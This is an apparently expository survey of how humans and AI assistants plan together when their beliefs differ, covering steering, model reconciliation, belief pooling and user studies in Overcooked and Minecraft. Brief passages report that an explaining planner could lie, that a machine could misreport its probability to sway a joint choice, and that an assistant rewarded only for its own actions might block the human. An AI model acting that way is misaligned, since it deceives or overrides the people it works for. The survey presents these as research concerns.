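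Suppose the human is right about the wand. The mixture of full and gentle steaming is then worth only 0.45, compared with 0.5 if the robot had served cold milk as she wanted. She loses 0.05, which equals the penalty for overriding. She can't lose more, because she could always have taken the jug. In a longer intervention game, she could likewise override at every step and follow her own plan. So if she knows what the machine will do and her model is correct, steering can never lose her more than the total penalty for overriding at every step. With γ = 0.95 and a penalty of 0.05 per step, that is at most 1 point.

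Making it easy for the human to override the machine limits the damage when the machine is wrong, but it also lets the human interfere when the machine is right. A designer who doesn't know whether the human or the machine is right has a good reason to keep overriding easy, even though the simulations seem to favor making it hard.

The machine can also be wrong about what the human believes. *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports experiments in which a machine could still help when its idea of the human's model was inaccurate. How much error the machine can tolerate depends on how closely it steers. Gentle steaming leaves the robot some margin, because it works as long as she puts the probability of scalding at about 0.44 or less. The best mixture leaves none, so if the robot thinks her probability is 0.40 and it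 is really 0.43, she takes the jug and the pair earns 0.45 instead of 0.8375.

### Explaining instead of steering

The robot could try to correct the human's model rather than plan around it. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call this *model reconciliation* in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In their main example, a Fetch robot has to carry a block to another place. The robot must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. A human who doesn't know this expects it to pick up the block and go, so tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step.

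The planner represents each party's model as a list of facts, such as "moving requires a tucked arm". An explanation is a set of corrections to the human's list, and it is *complete* if the robot's plan is optimal according to the corrected list. To find the shortest complete explanation, the planner starts from her list and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, until the plan is optimal. The Fetch robot only has to tell her that it must tuck in its arm before it moves.

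A short explanation may no longer justify the plan once she learns something else. If she later finds out that the robot must also lower its torso before moving, but doesn't know that tucking in the arm does this, she will expect an extra step and the robot's plan will look wrong again. A *monotonic* explanation prevents this by including enough facts that no further correction can make the plan look suboptimal. Here it includes the facts that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking in the arm lowers it.

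Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method on standard planning problems, using simulated human models from which they had randomly deleted facts. In a block-stacking task with ten differences between the models, the shortest complete explanation contained two or three facts, and the shortest monotonic one contained three to five. On one problem, the search for a complete explanation took 18 seconds when the models had three differences and nearly two hours when they had ten.

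In the jug example, the robot would need to correct only the human's estimate of the probability of scalding at full power. If she accepts that it is 0.1, she will also want full power, even if she is still mistaken about gentle steaming. The pair then earns 0.9, more than any amount of steering can achieve.

The method assumes that the planner knows the human's model, and that the human can plan as well as the planner and will accept its corrections. Choosing among explanations of the same length may also be hard. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites a study in which users attached different value to explanations that were equivalent in theory. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the planner's own model, and they point out that a planner without this restriction could lie. Even with the restriction, a correction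 may be false because the planner's model may be wrong too.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the human can also correct the robot. The robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. A user might ask why it can't open a drawer. A language model then searches the robot's records to find out whether the robot recognizes the drawer, whether it has located the drawer in the room, and whether something is preventing the action. If the robot replies that the drawer is already open, the user can say that it is closed, and the system changes its record.

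The researchers tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every case in which the robot had failed to locate an object. It was right 79% of the time about unmet conditions for an action, and 78% of the time when suggesting how to move the wheelchair for a better view. Some of the mistakes occurred because the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised accuracy on unmet conditions to 92%.

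Besch and colleagues have not yet run a user study. Their system reverses the assumption in the highway simulation, because it accepts what the user says when the user and the robot disagree about whether the drawer is open. This is sensible when the user can see the drawer and the robot's camera can't, but it would be less sensible for an accident probability, which neither of them can see.

People can make unhelpful choices because they care too little about the future, even when they have the facts right. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) considers people who give up on physical therapy for this reason. Suppose a patient loses 1 point for each of five sessions and then gains 10 points from recovering. With a discount factor of 0.5, the whole course is worth about −1.6 to her, so she quits.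 With 0.9, it is worth about +1.8. An app could temporarily raise her discount factor by asking her to imagine the future as if it were happening now, or reduce the burden of a session by offering a badge. Because these interventions change what she wants at that moment rather than what she believes, it would be even more important for her to have agreed to the goal.

### Inferring what the human believes

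Model reconciliation and steering both require knowing what the human believes. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer it from her behavior in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. They use the Boltzmann model of imperfect choice, but calculate each action's value with the transition probabilities she seems to believe in. Their algorithm takes her actions on tasks with known rewards and finds the transition probabilities that make those actions most likely.

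One task is rarely enough to infer her beliefs. If she always heads for the same target, the algorithm can explain anything she does by supposing she thinks every action leads straight there. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, because the algorithm then has to explain her actions in all of them with a single set of beliefs. In some cases it also helps to assume that she expects only results that some action could really produce.

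Once the system has an estimate of her beliefs, it can help without knowing her goal. When she chooses an action aᴴ, the system works out what she expects to happen next and chooses the action a that comes closest to producing it:

a = argmin D(T_human(s′ | s, aᴴ) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If she presses "left" because she thinks it moves her down, the system moves her down.

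Reddy and colleagues tested this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. People crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The algorithm compared 100 versions of the game's physics and found that the players' actions made the most sense in a slower game. With assistance, they had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

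The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%. The study compared this assistance only with no assistance, so some of the benefit may have come from the slower speed rather than from a correct estimate of what people believed. A third group with a simple speed limit could have separated these two effects.

This kind of assistance corrects mistakes about the immediate effect of an action. It wouldn't help the driver on the highway, who gets into the slow lane as she intended but misjudges how likely she is to crash in the fast lane.

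Knowing her beliefs can still help the machine understand what she wants. A robot that assumes the human shares its model will see her pull the milk away from the wand and conclude that she likes it cold. In Reddy and colleagues' grid simulation, a standard learning algorithm made this kind of mistake and didn't learn the person's reward function accurately until it had an estimate of her beliefs. An algorithm that tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time did much worse, which is why the method needs some tasks with known rewards.

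### Models of each other

A robot may have to act before it has a reliable estimate of the human's model. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) treats her model as another hidden part of the state. In the paper's *interactive POMDP*, each party has beliefs about the physical world and about the other party's model, which can include the other party's own beliefs. Each party updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the best action given them. The parties don't need to be in equilibrium or start from a common prior.

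Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that the human agrees with it about the wand or holds the beliefs in the table. If it steams gently every morning, it earns 0.8 each time and learns nothing about her beliefs. If it tries full power once, it earns 0.9 or 0.45, for an average of 0.675, and learns whether she agrees. After that it can use full power if she agrees and gentle steaming if she doesn't, for an average of 0.85 each morning. Trying full power first gives a higher average total if they will have at least four mornings together.

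Planning is difficult because her model may include a belief about the robot's model, which may include a belief about hers, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that with unlimited nesting, a planner can approach the optimal solution but never reach it in finite time. Even a few levels require a lot of computation. If the planner represents each belief by 100 samples, and every sample contains another belief, it needs 10,000 samples for two levels and a million for three. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) presents a sampling method that makes the beliefs more manageable but doesn't reduce the number of policies the planner has to consider.

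Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, stop at one level of nested beliefs because people rarely reason through many. Their framework separates the true task from each party's view of it, and separates what a party believes about itself from what the other thinks it believes. A robot can then represent that a person thinks she can lift a full pot, while itself believing that she can't. According to Zahedi and colleagues, most existing systems would treat these two beliefs as the same.

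The framework divides behavior into communicating a model, which includes reconciliation, and following one. Following a model includes choosing a plan that also makes sense to the other party and choosing an action to get a particular response, as the robot does when it steers. Zahedi and colleagues found that most systems pass information in only one direction. Most also attribute disagreements to different knowledge, although two parties with the same model can reach different decisions if one is better at planning.

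Zahedi and colleagues also point out that explanations depend on trust. Someone who trusts the robot too much may accept a false correction, and then she won't use the override when she needs it. Someone who trusts it too little may decide the robot has misunderstood the task. In the jug example, suppose the robot explains that full power is safe but can't tell whether the human believes it. If she does, full power earns 0.9, and if she doesn't, she takes the jug and they earn 0.45. The best steering policy earns 0.8375 without any explanation, so the robot should rely on its explanation only if the chance that she believes it is above about 0.86.

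## Can two sets of beliefs be merged into a single policy?

In the jug example, the robot planned with its own model and either worked around the human's beliefs or tried to correct them. That makes sense if the robot's model is better. When nobody knows which model is better, the human and the robot could instead combine their beliefs and plan with the result.

Merging is easy in principle if the human and the robot have a common prior. By Aumann's agreement theorem, once their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. To prove this, let C be everything that is common knowledge between them. C divides into pieces, one for each thing the human might have observed. If it is common knowledge that she gives the event a probability of 0.7, she would give it 0.7 in every piece, so its probability given C is also 0.7. By the same argument, the robot's probability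 must equal the event's probability given C, which is the same number for both because they share a prior.

Aumann also shows that two agents can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Suppose a key is equally likely to be in any of four drawers, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The human knows whether it is in the left pair or the right pair, and the robot knows only whether it is in drawer 4. If the key is in drawer 1, the human gives a probability of 1/2 that it is in an outer drawer. The robot has ruled out drawer 4, so it gives 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but the probabilities are not common knowledge, because the robot can't rule out drawer 3. If the key were there, the human would be unsure whether the robot's probability was 1/3 or 1.

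The human and the robot can resolve this by telling each other their probabilities. Suppose the robot announces 1/3. If the human knew the key was in the right-hand pair of drawers, she would conclude that it was in drawer 3 and lower her probability to zero. She stays at 1/2, so the robot rules out drawer 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

A person and a machine may not reach agreement this way. They would need a common prior, error-free calculations, trust in each other's announcements and an understanding of what the other could have observed. People rarely state a probability, let alone revise it over several rounds. Aumann observes that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic biases. A person could reasonably suspect a machine of such biases too.

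If a human and a robot only average their probabilities, they can lose information that they would have gained by sharing their evidence. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives an example with an urn that contains few white balls, say 10%. The human and the robot each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's. Both balls are white. Each gives a probability of 0.1 that the two balls match, so the average is also 0.1. But either would have said 0.9 after drawing a black ball, so anyone who hears both numbers can infer that both balls are white and the probability of a match is 1. The two should therefore share what they know first, and average their probabilities only if they still disagree.

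### Two ways to average

Suppose a phone is lost in a house, and there is time to search only one floor. Searching upstairs (act A) earns 1 point if the phone is upstairs (state X), and searching downstairs (act B) earns 1 point if it is downstairs (state Y). The human gives X a probability of 0.9, and the machine gives it 0.4. They have shared all their information, and neither will change its estimate.

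*Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of the two probabilities:

P(x) = w P_H(x) + (1 − w) P_M(x)

Here w is the human's weight, between 0 and 1. *Logarithmic pooling* multiplies the probabilities instead, using the weights as exponents, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(x) ∝ P_H(x)^w P_M(x)^(1−w)

With equal weights, linear pooling gives X a probability of 0.65 and logarithmic pooling gives it 0.71. Both favor searching upstairs.

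Now they call the phone, and the ring seems to come from below. They agree that this happens with probability 0.2 if the phone is upstairs and 0.8 if it is downstairs. By Bayes' rule, the human's probability for X falls to 0.69 and the machine's to 0.14, for an average of 0.42. But if they had averaged first and then updated the 0.65, they would have got

(0.65 × 0.2) / (0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.8) = 0.13 / 0.41 ≈ 0.32

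Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, note that taking the arithmetic average of beliefs and then updating it generally gives a different result from updating each belief first. Logarithmic pooling avoids this problem, and gives 0.38 whether the beliefs are pooled before or after updating.

Logarithmic pooling has a different problem, because it can overrule something both parties agree on. Suppose they are deciding whether to buy milk:

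| | Carton is empty | Milk is sour | Milk is fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Machine | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Linear pool | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.35 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.69 |

If the aim is to buy milk exactly when they need it, both parties want to buy. The linear pool also favors buying, but the logarithmic pool gives a probability of 0.69 that the milk is fine. It penalizes each reason for needing milk because one party or the other considers that reason very unlikely.

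Linear pooling can't overrule them in this way. Pivato and Tchouante state a stronger result for cases where everyone agrees which of two outcomes is better. Under standard assumptions, a group respects every unanimous preference between acts with those two outcomes if and only if its belief is a weighted average of its members' beliefs. Searching for the phone is such a case, since the only outcomes are finding it or not.

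### One plan for two models

Linear pooling and Bayesian updating are compatible if the weights are allowed to change. This follows from a result about *Pareto optimal* policies, those that no other policy can improve on for one party without making the other worse off. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that every such policy maximizes a weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities,

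w E_H[U_H; π] + (1 − w) E_M[U_M; π]

for some weight w. (The proof assumes that the machine can choose at random between whole policies before it starts.) Each expectation uses that party's own beliefs. If both have the same utility function U, the sum can be rewritten as

Σ [w P_H(τ; π) + (1 − w) P_M(τ; π)] U(τ)

where τ runs over everything that could happen from start to finish. The expression in brackets is the linear pool of their beliefs. Maximizing the weighted sum is therefore the same as planning with the mixture.

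A planner can treat the mixture as a single POMDP. It imagines a coin toss at the start that decides whether the world follows the human's model, with probability w, or the machine's. It never sees the coin, so its belief about the result changes with what it observes:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability that party gave to the observations

For the phone, the calculation is:

| | Human | Machine | Mixture |
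|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of upstairs, before the ring | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Probability of a ring from below | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Weight after the ring | 0.32 | 0.68 | |
| Probability of upstairs, after the ring | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

The machine expected such a ring more than the human did, so it gains weight. Averaging their updated beliefs with the new weights gives 0.32, the same as updating the original mixture. The earlier figure of 0.42 came from leaving the weights at one half. (It is a coincidence that the human's weight and the mixture's probability are both 0.32.)

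The planner has to mix the two parties' probabilities for whole histories, not for each step. For example, if the human thinks the steam wand will scald a jug of milk with probability 0.6 and the robot thinks the probability is 0.1, an equal mixture gives 0.35 for the first jug. If that jug is scalded, the weight on the human's beliefs rises from 0.5 to 0.86 and the mixture's probability for the second jug rises to 0.53, even though neither party's own estimate changes. A planner that averaged the transition probabilities once would use 0.35 for every jug.

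The weighted sum also covers parties who want different things. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) explain in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* that, in that case, the party whose beliefs better predict the observations gains more influence over the goal as well as over the predictions.

Critch illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to half a cake, which is worth 20.

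A robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed, equal weights would always split the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. Critch proves that no fixed weights give both of them 27. If the weights shift, the robot in effect settles a bet between them. Alice's weight rises to 0.9 when the cake looks red, and giving her the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it.

### A bet on a frozen lake

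Desai and colleagues tested the shifting weights in FrozenLake, a simulated grid on which an agent walks towards a goal. The agent acted on behalf of two simulated principals. The first wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move succeeds. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice is slippery, so moves fail with probability 0.2.

In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent first headed for goal 2, but after eight moves it turned and went to goal 1. Each success multiplies the odds on the first principal's model by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes multiply them by about six. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move went wrong. The first principal had given a failed move a probability of zero, so its weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

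Simulating 100 continuations at each step under the losing principal's beliefs gave an estimate of how much reward that principal still expected. In the first run, the second principal's expected reward fell sharply only when the agent turned away. In the second run, the first principal's expected reward collapsed immediately.

Desai and colleagues warn that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation, but the simulated principals could not do so. The experiment therefore confirms that the agent behaves as the theorem predicts and shows when the temptation would arise, but it does not show how a person would respond. It also did not test principals with a shared goal, for whom a change in the weights would affect only the agent's predictions.

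### A plan that one party won't follow

A shared goal doesn't remove the temptation to abandon the merged policy. After the ring, the mixture gives downstairs a probability of 0.68, so the merged policy is to search there. This policy is coherent, because a single planner who started at 0.65 would do the same. But the human still gives upstairs a probability of 0.69, so she will go upstairs if she is the one who has to search.

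She could have objected before the call, too, because her beliefs favored always going upstairs. The merged policy is to go downstairs if the ring comes from below and upstairs otherwise. It finds the phone 80% of the time wherever the phone is, so both parties value it at 0.80. Always going upstairs is worth 0.90 by her beliefs and 0.40 by the machine's.

A merged policy therefore has to meet an extra condition if both parties are to carry it out. Whenever a party has to act, its part must be at least as good, by its own beliefs, as anything else it could do:

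Eᵢ[U | h; πᵢ, πⱼ] ≥ Eᵢ[U | h; πᵢ′, πⱼ]

This condition must hold for each party i, every history h in which that party has to act, and every alternative policy πᵢ′. It is the best-response test with each party using its own probabilities. Engineers can program a machine to carry out a policy that isn't optimal under its own model, so in practice the condition mainly restricts what the plan can assign to the human. A robot that plans around the human's beliefs is already subject to this restriction.

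In the phone example, the only policy the human will follow is to go upstairs whether or not it rings. This policy is worth 0.65 when averaged over the two parties' beliefs, so requiring a policy she will follow lowers the average value by 0.15 points. The value falls by 0.40 under the machine's beliefs and rises by 0.10 under the human's. Giving her beliefs a larger weight doesn't avoid the loss, because the mixture favors going upstairs after a ring only if her initial weight is above 0.8, and the resulting policy is then still to go upstairs regardless.

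Gathering more evidence may be a better option. Suppose they call the phone again, and the second ring is as informative as the first and independent of it. If it also comes from below, her probability for upstairs falls to 0.36 and she will search downstairs. If it comes from above, her probability returns to 0.9 and she will search upstairs. Either way she follows the second ring, which is right 80% of the time regardless of what she or the machine believes about where the phone is. She prefers this to going upstairs at once, which she values at 0.69, as long as the delay lowers the score by less than about 0.11 points. The machine would rather search downstairs immediately, but by its beliefs a second call is much better than letting her go upstairs. This works only because they agree on how strongly a ring indicates the phone's location.

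Critch discusses a weaker condition, that each party should expect at least as much from the agreement as from its best alternative without one. Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee even this, since a policy that serves one party and ignores the other can be Pareto optimal. The phone plan also fails this condition if the human can search alone, because she expects 0.90 from going straight upstairs.

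Another open problem on Critch's list is getting the parties to report their beliefs honestly. A shared goal doesn't solve this either, because a party might exaggerate in order to help. If they had to choose a floor without calling the phone, under the equal mixture they would go upstairs, which the machine expects to fail 60% of the time. The machine could get them to go downstairs by reporting a probability below 0.1 for upstairs instead of its real 0.4, which would bring the average below one half.

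### Agreeing for different reasons

Unanimity can be a poor reason to adopt a policy. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who are about to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so he should fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Each puts his own chance at 85% or more, so both want the duel. But they can't both be right, because their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%.

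Mongin uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people agree on what to do but not on why. In his formal example, they disagree both about which outcome is better and about which state is more likely, and the disagreements cancel out. Gilboa and colleagues propose that society should have to follow a unanimous preference only for choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities. They prove that society's beliefs must then be a linear combination of its members' beliefs, and its utility function a linear combination of their utility functions.

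The duel can't happen between a human and a machine with a shared goal, because they agree about which outcome is better. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes counting a unanimous preference only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. No such beliefs exist for the duel, since the two chances of winning can't both exceed 5/6. The cake bet also fails the test, because Alice prefers it to half a cake only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. So the policy that Critch's theorem recommends for the cake rests on spurious unanimity.

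When the human and the machine share a goal, every unanimous preference passes this test. If the human prefers a plan given her beliefs, the machine would prefer it too given those beliefs, so her beliefs can justify the plan for both. The weighted sum is therefore easier to defend for them than for Alice and Bob.

The reasons can still conflict. In the milk example, the human wants to buy milk because she thinks the carton is empty, and the machine wants to because it thinks the milk is sour. Mongin considers a stricter rule, under which unanimity counts only if people agree on the underlying probability rankings as well as the utilities. The human and the machine meet even this rule, because both give a probability of 0.65 that they need milk and the rule doesn't consider why they think so.

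Whether that matters depends on where their beliefs come from. If their beliefs differ only because their priors do, buying milk is reasonable, because both think they probably need it. But suppose the human has smelled the milk and knows it isn't sour, while the machine has weighed the carton and knows it isn't empty. Together they have good evidence that the milk is fine, and the logarithmic pool, whose result contradicted both their views, was closer to the truth. Pivato and Tchouante discuss such cases as *complementary ignorance*. A planner that receives only the probabilities in the table can't distinguish the two situations. It would have to ask the human why she thinks the carton is empty.

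## How do assistants built on these models perform with real people?

Most tests of these models use a program in place of a real person. One well-known line of work began with an easier problem, where the person and the machine both know the goal and only have to achieve it together.

### Cooking with a stranger

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, as often as they can before time runs out. Both see the whole kitchen and share the points.

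Self-play had already produced programs that beat experts at Go, but Carroll and colleagues explain why it works less well in a cooperative cooking game. In a competitive game, the program plans for the strongest possible opponent, so a human mistake can only help it. In their example, it gets 7 points instead of the predicted 3. When the program and the human share a reward, the program plans for the best possible partner, so it chooses an option that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner but earns 1 when the human makes a mistake.

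Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players (*behavior cloning*). They then trained an agent to cook with this network. In the user study, 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one of three agents. The agent trained with the imitation network scored significantly higher overall than the two trained only with other AI agents. It scored higher than both in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two.

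In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents without a human model usually acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people learned to give way. That learning may be why the agent with a human model had a smaller advantage than in simulation. Its human model was an imitation that never learned during a game, so the agent had no practice with partners who adapt, like the people who chose bottles with a robot arm.

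*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent for several ways of playing. In a study with 25 people, this agent scored higher in the ring-shaped kitchen than the 3.25 points people averaged with an expert human partner.

Carroll and colleagues had also suggested that an agent trained in many different kitchens might learn habits general enough to work with people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent without human data, using computer-generated kitchens and six AI partners, each at several stages of training. In a study with 73 people, it scored significantly higher than five other agents in two kitchens it had never seen, although four of the others had trained in those kitchens. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

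Training in varied kitchens alone may not be enough for an agent to work well with new partners. In a simpler task, two agents had to meet at one of two places. When both the places and the partner were new, an agent that had trained in varied environments but only with itself scored about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' agent.

All these agents assume that the human wants only points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, even though it takes many extra moves. An agent that has practiced only with efficient onion cooks spoils her soup. To help her, it has to allow that she may want something other than points.

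### A house the assistant can't see

In the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues designed, a human and an assistant build a house together, but only the human has the blueprint. The building space has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which can be empty or hold one of nine kinds of block. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and loses 1 point if it moves the building further away. There are roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and more than 20,000 possible actions, though most actions are impossible at any given moment.

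Some help requires little knowledge of the goal. For example, once the human has outlined a foundation, the assistant can dig it out. Helping with decorations is harder because the assistant has to know which block goes where.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy towards actions that led to better results than expected. PPO has to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy signal. The shared reward also depends on what the human does, and even a sensible guess about a block can turn out to be wrong. Early in training, nearly all guesses are wrong. If the assistant places a block that has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

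p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is negative whenever p is below one half. Doing nothing earns zero, so PPO learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. AlphaZero is given the rules of its game, so it can work out the result of any move. An assistant can't do this without predicting the human's next action and her blueprint.

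The network therefore has four outputs. The first two, as in AlphaZero, estimate which actions are promising and how much reward is likely to follow. The third gives the probability of each kind of block at each location in the finished house, and the fourth predicts the human's next action. 1,100 separate predictions are enough to estimate the reward for a block, so the network doesn't have to list 10⁴⁰⁰ houses.

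To choose an action, the assistant repeats these steps many times:

1. Starting from the present situation, pick an action for the assistant that looks valuable or that the search has not yet tried much.
2. Draw an action for the human from the network's predictions.
3. Work out the next state and estimate the reward by averaging over the possible houses: R̂ = Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) p(θ | h′), where h′ is the history including both new actions.
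4. Continue until the search reaches a situation it has not seen before, and let the network estimate what that situation is worth.
5. Use the result to update the value of every action that led there.

If a location has an 80% chance of being brick, for example, placing a brick there earns 0.6 points on average. At 40%, it loses 0.2 points on average, so the assistant should wait or do something else. The network makes new predictions after each imagined human action, so the search can also account for what the assistant might learn by waiting.

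In training, the program knows the blueprint and can compare the predictions with it. The network also learns to predict the actions the simulated human took, the rewards that followed and the choices made by the search. On 1,000 houses that had not appeared in training, the results with an imitation-based simulated human were:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
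|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

One of the adjustments to PPO training rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might then stop the human from acting so that it could earn the reward itself.

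AssistanceZero did just as well when it used the trained network without searching, so extra computation during play doesn't explain its advantage. In a separate test, the assistant built 25% of the house when its network could remember earlier steps, but nothing useful when it couldn't.

### Which simulated human?

An assistant that does well with a simulated human can still do badly with a real one. To choose a better simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in Minecraft over 18 sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

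They compared three kinds of human model. Reward-based models try to build the house as well as they can. One of them, a PPO agent with a bonus for varied behavior, approximates the Boltzmann model of imperfect choice. Imitation models copy the recorded actions. The third kind, called piKL, searches for actions that earn a high reward but stays close to what the imitation model would do. Four of the eight models they tested are enough to show the pattern:

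| Human model | Error in predicting people working alone | House completed after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The error is the *cross-entropy*, which is high when a model gives a low probability to what people did. The reward-based models predicted people badly and built much faster than people do. Imitation predicted individual actions best but built more slowly than people, probably because small mistakes led it into situations the recorded players had never been in. The combined model predicted people almost as well as imitation did and built at nearly human speed.

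The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with reward-based human models did worst, and those trained with piKL did best overall. Six of the eight test partners were based on the recorded games, which may have favored assistants trained on the same data. Even so, an assistant that expects an efficient builder is a poor choice for someone who builds like the people in the recordings.

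### Sixteen people and four ways to build

For the human study, Laidlaw and colleagues compared an assistant trained with the combined model to an imitation-trained assistant, which had learned to predict builders' actions from 10,000 simulated sessions and then to copy the expert helper. The imitation-trained assistant reduced the simulated human's building actions from 245 to 241, while AssistanceZero reduced them to 179.

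Sixteen people took part. Each built the same house five times, first alone for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human who couldn't see the blueprint. The order varied between participants so that practice would not favor any one condition, and nobody was told which assistant they had. The average ratings for helpfulness, out of 5, were:

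| Helper | Rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained assistant | 1.7 | ±0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ±0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | ±0.5 |

People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. They were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and broke the others.

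This is good evidence that planning under uncertainty about a goal can help real people, even when there are far too many possible goals to list. It is weaker evidence against imitation, because the imitation-trained assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to copy. The researchers left out a full comparison with RLHF, partly because it is hard to judge a single action such as a step to the left. The expert human was still clearly better, by almost a point.

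The human's half of the joint policy remains unsolved. AssistanceZero solves an assistance POMDP, in which the human's policy is fixed, so it doesn't work out how she should build to make herself easier to help. She might place one block at each corner of the roof before filling in the rest, so that the assistant could see the roof's size after four actions. If the human and the assistant both knew this habit, they might do better than either pair in the study. The participants had little chance to develop such a habit because each built only one house with each assistant.

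Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the same method might train language models, with chat messages as actions and written task descriptions as goals. Because the method needs a simulated human, a language model would play the user.

Timing is a problem for any such assistant. *MindZero* (2026) describes a smaller building task in which a helper has to work out which two colored blocks a person wants to put together. If the helper waits until it is certain, there is little left to do, but acting on a wrong early guess can waste more of the person's time than a correct one would have saved.

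### When people guess what the machine wants

The person is also watching the assistant. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fire that a human and an AI system can put out only with both a hydrant and an extinguisher. The human is closer to the hydrant. An AI that expects her to take the nearest tool will make the long trip to the extinguisher. An AI that knows she is watching can head for the hydrant itself and let her fetch the extinguisher, when that is faster overall.

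In the main experiment, two players move around an eight-by-eight grid. Each can reach a star or a triangle, and they score only if both reach the same shape without colliding. They cannot tell each other which shape they are heading for.

Yu and colleagues first trained a model to predict people's moves, using games played by 190 people. It predicted 79% of moves in new games, compared with 45% for a model that assumed people take the shortest path. They then added a model of how people infer the AI's goal, which assumes that people expect the AI to move as a person would and update their beliefs about its goal by Bayes' rule. This is a form of level-k reasoning in which the human interprets the AI.

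In simulation, the best AI depended on whether the human made such inferences:

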